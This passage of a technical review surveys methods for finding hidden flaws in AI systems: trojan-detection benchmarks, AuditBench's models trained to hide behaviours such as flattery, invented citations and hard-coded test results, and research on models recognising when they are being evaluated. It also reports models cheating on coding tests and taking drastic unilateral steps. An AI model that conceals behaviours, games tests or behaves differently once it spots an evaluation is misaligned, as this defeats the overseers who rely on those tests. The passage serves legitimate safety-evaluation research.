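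The way they chose the neurons may have made things worse. They ran validation images through the network, doubled each neuron's activation in turn, and kept the ten neurons that raised the target output most. Doubling has no effect on an inactive neuron, so this procedure can't select a neuron that fires only for a smiley emoji if no validation image contains one. A tester who picks an agent's most important channels from ordinary levels could likewise miss a channel that matters in an adversarial level, because it may hardly be active in the ordinary ones.

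The benchmark is therefore good evidence against looking at a few important neurons one by one, but weaker evidence against reading internal features in general. It also measured whether people recognised a trigger, not how many failures they then produced, and it didn't give the nine methods equal computing time.

### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

Planting a trojan tends to create a strong link between one trigger and one output, while a natural weakness may depend on several weak cues together, as the maze agent's choice of direction depends on several distances. The researchers also chose triggers that the public would recognise, and each survey question listed the right answer among the options, whereas a tester looking for unknown flaws has no list to choose from. Casper and colleagues warn that finding trojans may be much easier than real debugging, which makes scores below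 50 per cent more discouraging.

A method that fails to find an arbitrary link, such as one between forks and cicadas, can still be useful, because nobody needs to find such links in an ordinary network. But a link between baseballs and sharks follows from what the network has learned, and a detector can reveal it.

### The competition that followed

The network also contained four secret trojans, which became part of a public competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The best earlier method had led people to the right trigger 49 per cent of the time, and one entry set a new record with an improved version of the generated patches.

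Entrants could use any method on the secret trojans, whose triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The improved patches and a method called TextCAVs identified all four. Two other entries identified three each, and an entry that used SNAFUE identified only the spoon.

TextCAVs is the more interesting success for testers who want to work from internal features. It translates a word, such as "carrot", into a direction in the network's activations, then calculates how much a small push in that direction would raise the target output. It needs no pictures of carrots, so testers can check any concept they can name. It also avoids picking silent neurons, because testers supply the concepts and the method ranks them by the network's response.

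Both successful methods also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs was used to find concepts that affected the trojaned network more than they affected an ordinary ImageNet model, and this comparison filtered out the normal features of the target class. A tester rarely has a version of an agent without the unknown flaw. An earlier checkpoint might work if the flaw appeared late in training, but not if it was there all along.

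The combined results of the benchmark and the competition showed that people could find every patch and natural-feature trojan with at least one method, but could not find the style trojans.

### Planted triggers in language models

A 2023 competition on language models gave a much less encouraging result. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Entrants knew all the target outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the remaining triggers within two days of computing on one high-end graphics chip. The scoring separately measured how closely their guesses resembled the real triggers and whether they produced the target output.

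The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for resemblance to the planted triggers, roughly what one gets by drawing random sentences similar to the known triggers. They did far better at producing the target output, because the searches found many strings that worked but that nobody had planted. Gradient-based search therefore succeeded at finding failures but did no better than chance at recovering triggers, so the result of a comparison between methods can depend on which of the two it counts.

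Other competitions have covered more kinds of model. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), the TrojAI programme ran 27 tasks between 2020 and 2024, and its models included reinforcement-learning agents. Entrants had to detect or remove trojans, not build environments that trigger them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) discusses how well the detectors work on natural trojans.

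### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of tools for language models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering only certain users or inventing citations, and not to admit to it. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and the audit succeeded if at least one was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

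| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied beginnings of an answer for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools are black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained most thoroughly against confession. SAEs made little difference on any group.

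SAE features helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On one such model, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without an additional tool and in 8 with an SAE, where it used features for AI governance and criticism of government to decide what to ask. With each of two black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of the 16 runs.

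The three best black-box tools had an advantage because a second language model wrote a varied set of inputs for each. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The SAE tool drew its features from 50 generic prompts, so it could not show a feature that none of those prompts activated. A fairer comparison would run the SAE on the same varied inputs.

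Finding a relevant feature was also not enough. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. These audits failed at turning a detector into a test, which is the core of the understanding-first approach.

Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. If so, white-box tools would have less usable information about behaviours that arise naturally than they had about these trained ones.

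### Natural failures with a known answer

A benchmark could use natural flaws that a large search has already found, instead of planted ones. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that made this model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs.

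Kane and colleagues briefly trained the model on examples of each behaviour while updating only a small share of the trainable weights, reasoning that a model learns a behaviour faster if it already tends towards it. Updating 5 per cent of those weights achieved 64 per cent of the full-training score for false claims about code, but 0 per cent for the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from.

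This doesn't produce a test, since the tester still has no prompt that makes the unmodified model misbehave. It could help the tester decide where to search by ruling out hypotheses with a very low $q$ in the break-even formula. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. But their design would suit feature-guided tests well, because the earlier search supplies a natural failure and two behaviours that serve as controls.

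### The head-to-head results

The table collects the direct comparisons from this and earlier sections. Internal features helped most when the alternative was close to a blind guess, as with random neurons in CLIP, and less when it was already a good search. Only three rows concern agents that act in an environment over many steps, and none of those involved a person choosing tests from a feature they had described.

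| Study and system | Arms | Budget | Outcome | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues, CLIP | Random neurons; neurons chosen by their effect | 100 images per run, three runs | 0 to 1.3 images fooled CLIP; 5.3 to 22.7 | Cost of describing neurons; no gradient arm |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Extra sentence about John; about Mary | One added sentence | Wrong name preferred 0.4% of the time; 23% | Cost of tracing the circuit |
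| Casper and colleagues, SNAFUE on ImageNet | Pieces of target-class pictures; pictures matched by activations | Same screening ratio | 10.4% of patches worked; 6.9% | No random pictures; control showed the target |
| Casper and colleagues, trojans in ResNet-50 | Nine ways of picturing triggers | Ten pictures per trojan, 100 people per method | None above 50%; inner neurons below output neuron | Computing time; flaws were planted |
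| *DeepGD*, neural networks | White-box selection; black-box selection | Same number of tests | Black-box 15 points ahead of best white-box | No arm used understood features |
| Ren and colleagues, language models | Random mutation; mutation guided by activations | 10,000 inputs each | 1,589 changed answers; 2,045 | Extra computation; distinct failures |
| Graham and colleagues, features in Gemma 2 2B | GPT-4o; gradient-based search | Same 102 features | Peak activation 0.45; 3.79 | No failure measured |
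| Maloyan and colleagues, planted triggers | Random similar sentences; best competition entries | Two days on one chip for entries | Both about 0.16 for resemblance | Flaws were planted; many other strings worked |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Chat only; best black-box tool; white-box tools | 25,000 investigator tokens | 35.5%; 58.0%; gains on easiest models only | Tools' own computation; variety of inputs |
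| Jao and Lampinen, Gemma 3 | Random choice; value probe | 96 replies each | Peak score 0.72 to 0.74; 0.79 to 0.85 | Cost of training the probe; distinct failures |
| Casper, Killian and colleagues, football agents | Adversary without activations; with them | 50 million steps each | With activations, same level after a tenth of the training | Activations of a different agent |
| Uesato and colleagues, humanoid agents | Random starts; learned failure predictor | Run until first fall | 110,000 episodes; 33 | No internal features; only first failure counted |
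| *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, BipedalWalker | Random tests; MDPFuzz | Same time | 8,026 crashes; 11,945 | No internal features; crashes may share causes |

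## Whether the agent recognises the environment as a test

All of these comparisons assume that an agent which fails in a test would also fail in the same situation in use. This is a safe assumption for a CoinRun agent, which sees only pictures of a level, regardless of who built it. But a language-model agent may notice signs that a website or an email thread is staged, and then act differently. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test "evaluation awareness". If it affects behaviour, an agent may pass only because it spotted the test, or fail because it treated the situation as fiction. Tests built from internal features could be especially easy to spot, because the tester deliberately puts an unusual cue in them.

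Framing changes what models do, though not always in the expected direction. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent of those with an introduction that mentioned a grader, and 12.2 per cent of those with an introduction that called the situation real. Calling it hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model but hardly changed the average. A tester therefore can't assume that a model will behave better in a test because it recognises it as one.

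### Measuring recognition

The simplest measure of recognition is how often a model mentions a test without being asked. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. But a model may recognise a test and not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute in which unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6, while the rate at which the model identified tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent.

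Asking afterwards has its own problem, which is that models also call real conversations tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore show a judge model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. They repeat this with $N$ real transcripts $d_1, \dots, d_N$ and calculate the realism win rate of the test transcript $e$:

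$$W(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge ranks } e \text{ as more realistic than } d_i\big]$$

If the judge can't tell them apart, the rate should be around 50 per cent. This measures what a model can detect when told to look, so it probably overstates what the model notices while working.

The third measure is a probe on the model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt introduces a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The probe's direction is the average difference between the two:

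$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(h(x_i^{\text{real}}) - h(x_i^{\text{test}})\big), \qquad s(x) = h(x)^\top \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h(x)$ denotes the activations at the last token of prompt $x$, and a low score $s(x)$ means the prompt looks like a test. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 in all six models studied.

These measures often disagree. Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's scores with how clearly each model's output mentioned a test, and the rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. This may be partly because at least 93.9 per cent of outputs showed no sign of recognition, which left the probe little to predict. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of awareness and its effects across models, and only one of the 15 correlations was significant. As a compromise, *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* proposes using the model's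 output probabilities to estimate how likely it was to mention a test, even if it didn't.

### Editing the environment until it looks real

A tester with white-box access could use a probe to make an environment less artificial:

1. Run the agent and record the probe's score at every step.
2. Find the step where the score moves towards "test", and change the new material at that step one item at a time. In a simulated shop, the cause might be a customer called "Test User" or prices that are all round numbers.
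3. Replace the items that affect the score and run the agent again.
4. Make as many random edits to another copy of the environment, as a control.
5. Check that the feature behind the test still fires, since the edits may have removed the trigger too.

Nobody appears to have published this full procedure for an environment with many steps, but *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar one on 371 short role-play prompts. It used a probe that reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, taken from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). A language model rewrote each prompt in seven ways to make it more natural, and the researchers kept the version that the probe scored as most like real use. This raised the share of prompts above the probe's threshold for real use from 14.8 to 26.4 per cent, while random edits raised it to 15.1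 per cent. Across six models, the share of deceptive answers then fell by about 25 percentage points.

The probe clearly helped choose versions that it scored as more realistic, but the change in behaviour is harder to interpret. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the manager asks what happened. In the new version, a person describes the same problem and asks what to tell the manager. Claude made up an excuse in the first case and advised honesty in the second. Lying in character and advising someone to lie are different tasks, so the models may have become more honest without any change in whether they recognised a test. The random-edit control doesn't settle this, because it covered the probe's scores but not the models' answers.

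Testers can also use this kind of direction to steer the agent. Steering changes the agent's activations but doesn't make the environment more realistic, so the tester studies a modified agent. When Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards "test", the models' scores for mentioning a test rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Nayan and colleagues steered three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and its compliance with harmful requests fell by 7.5 percentage points when they steered towards real use and rose by the same amount when they steered the opposite way. Random directions had no such effect. This is good evidence that a model's internal distinction between tests and real use can influence its behaviour.

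### The same tasks in real and simulated use

A test might look like a test because its environment is unconvincing or because people rarely give an AI that kind of task. The UK AI Security Institute tried to separate these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with logs of the institute's staff using Claude Code, a coding agent. A language model summarised the tasks in those logs, and the researchers ran the same tasks in a simulation built on Petri, with a system prompt and tools modelled on the real product. Because the tasks were the same, any difference that a model noticed between the logs and the simulated runs had to come from the environment.

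The models could hardly pick out the simulation in pairwise comparisons. The best one was right 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance. In 74 per cent of pairs, Sonnet 4.5 judged the ordinary Petri transcript more test-like than the improved one.

The researchers then used the simulation to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They found no sabotage, but the models could distinguish these runs from the logs, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.5 said it might be in a test in 17.1 per cent of runs, and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3 per cent. Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion does less harm if the same task would also make the model suspicious in real use. This is reasonable for tasks that agents already do, but nobody has logs of an agent being offered a chance to sabotage its successor, so the argument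 can't be checked for that task.

Kissane and colleagues found the same division. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the average win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent in coding tasks where the agent had to pass an impossible test. The same resources left the win rate near zero in a scenario where the agent faced shutdown, but rewriting that scenario raised it to 15.0 per cent. The more realistic coding audits didn't significantly change how often the agent cheated, so the artificial look may not have mattered much for that model and task. Both studies relied entirely on text.

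### Spending more computation on realism

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two further improvements to Petri. In the first, critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses whichever of the two looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four remaining versions are compared in pairs, and the winner goes into the audit. The second improvement, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real coding product such as Claude Code and intercepts the traffic, so that the system prompt and tool definitions are genuine.

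The table gives realism win rates. The coding audits used a separate set of scenarios.

| Model | Petri | With critique refinement | Petri, coding | With DISH, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods help, but every figure is far below 50 per cent. Even when the researchers recreated 50 real Claude Code tasks, neither method alone reached 20 per cent on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The earlier UK study found near-chance results on tasks of this kind. The two studies used different simulations and judging prompts, which could explain the gap, but newer models may also be better at spotting a simulation.

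Ahlqvist and colleagues also checked whether using the extra computation for longer audits would have worked better. They gave ordinary Petri 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches, at 59 to 81 per cent of the measured cost of critique refinement. On Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for refinement on the same scenarios. But the branch with the worst behaviour was worse than what refinement typically produced. A tester who only wants to find failures would do better with the longer audits, provided the model isn't behaving well just because it recognises them as tests.

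The refined audits were more realistic but followed their written scenarios less closely, especially for GPT-5.5, where the score for following the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In ordinary audits, this model sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it had found evidence of wrongdoing, been bluntly ordered to drop the matter, and had nobody else to turn to. The refined audits never created that situation, so the behaviour disappeared. Making a feature-guided test more realistic could likewise remove the failure it is meant to trigger, if the cue that triggers the failure is also what looks artificial.

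This study also used only text, apart from a variant that read the model's output probabilities. The same model guided the edits and later judged realism, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the edits to that model's judgments. However, other models scored how often the tested model mentioned a test, and that rate generally fell.

### A model that marks what it doesn't say

To check whether activations reveal unspoken recognition, researchers need to know when it occurs. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a model organism, a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training removed most discussion of tests and of the symbol from the model's reasoning. They then used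 the symbol as a label for whether the model believed it was in a test when it gave each answer.

The table shows how often it appeared when the system prompt identified the model as one of this family.

| Prompts | Nothing said about a test | Told it is a test | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
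| Real users' chats (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used three kinds of tool: a set of ten probes, a method that translates activations into words, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. All were built on the original model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUC was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best version of the translation method, and 0.63 for the best version of the question-answering model. On one set, all three were close to chance.

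One probe direction predicted the symbol no better than chance just before the model began to reason (median AUC 0.49). But steering the model along that direction towards "test" raised the symbol's rate on harmful requests from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent. A direction can therefore influence recognition without detecting it well, so a tester shouldn't choose a probe for scoring environments just because it steers well.

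These results are discouraging for editing environments with a probe, but they may not apply to agents. The symbol mostly followed exam-like formats, and in one set of agent tasks it appeared in only 0.4 per cent of runs, even when models were told in the prompt that the task was a test. The retraining may also have changed the activations that the probes read. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report better results with models trained to write code differently in tests. After they removed every detected mention of a test from the reasoning, probes trained on other kinds of text still had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.71.

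### When the probe falls silent

The main danger in this approach is that the tester edits the environment until the probe no longer responds, while the agent still recognises the test from something the probe doesn't read. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how easily this could happen. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, classified 94.5 per cent of real users' requests as tests once a language model had rewritten them in benchmark format, but classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests. A tester who relied on this probe would see the score drop after removing the answer options, but would learn almost nothing about whether the agent was still suspicious.

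One remedy is to train the probe on examples in which format and purpose vary separately. When Devbunova did this, false alarms fell to 7.2 per cent, and the probe detected all the conversational tests. But the test examples came from the same four collections as the training examples, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise the collections. The retrained probe still misclassified every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as real use.

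Nayan and colleagues offer some evidence that probes can track more than wording. After they rewrote questions about whether a model was under its developers' oversight, one model's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent. A probe trained on the original questions still separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.98). This is also a potential problem for text-only methods, because an edit can change a model's answers about its situation while leaving the internal distinction intact.

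A tester can also check the result with measures that were not used in the editing, such as a second probe trained on different data or a pairwise comparison by another model. If several independent measures agree, the edits are less likely to have exploited a quirk of one probe. The goal should be a score within the range that real logs produce, since some real use looks like a test.

The most direct check is to steer the agent towards "test" and towards "real use" in the finished environment, with random directions as a control, and see whether the failure rate changes. If the rate hardly changes even though the steering demonstrably works, recognition probably isn't affecting the result much. The check requires a direction that represents recognition and little else. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four published methods for finding such a direction on the model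 Kimi-K2.5. Only one worked on that model, and steering along the direction it found also changed how harmful the model was.
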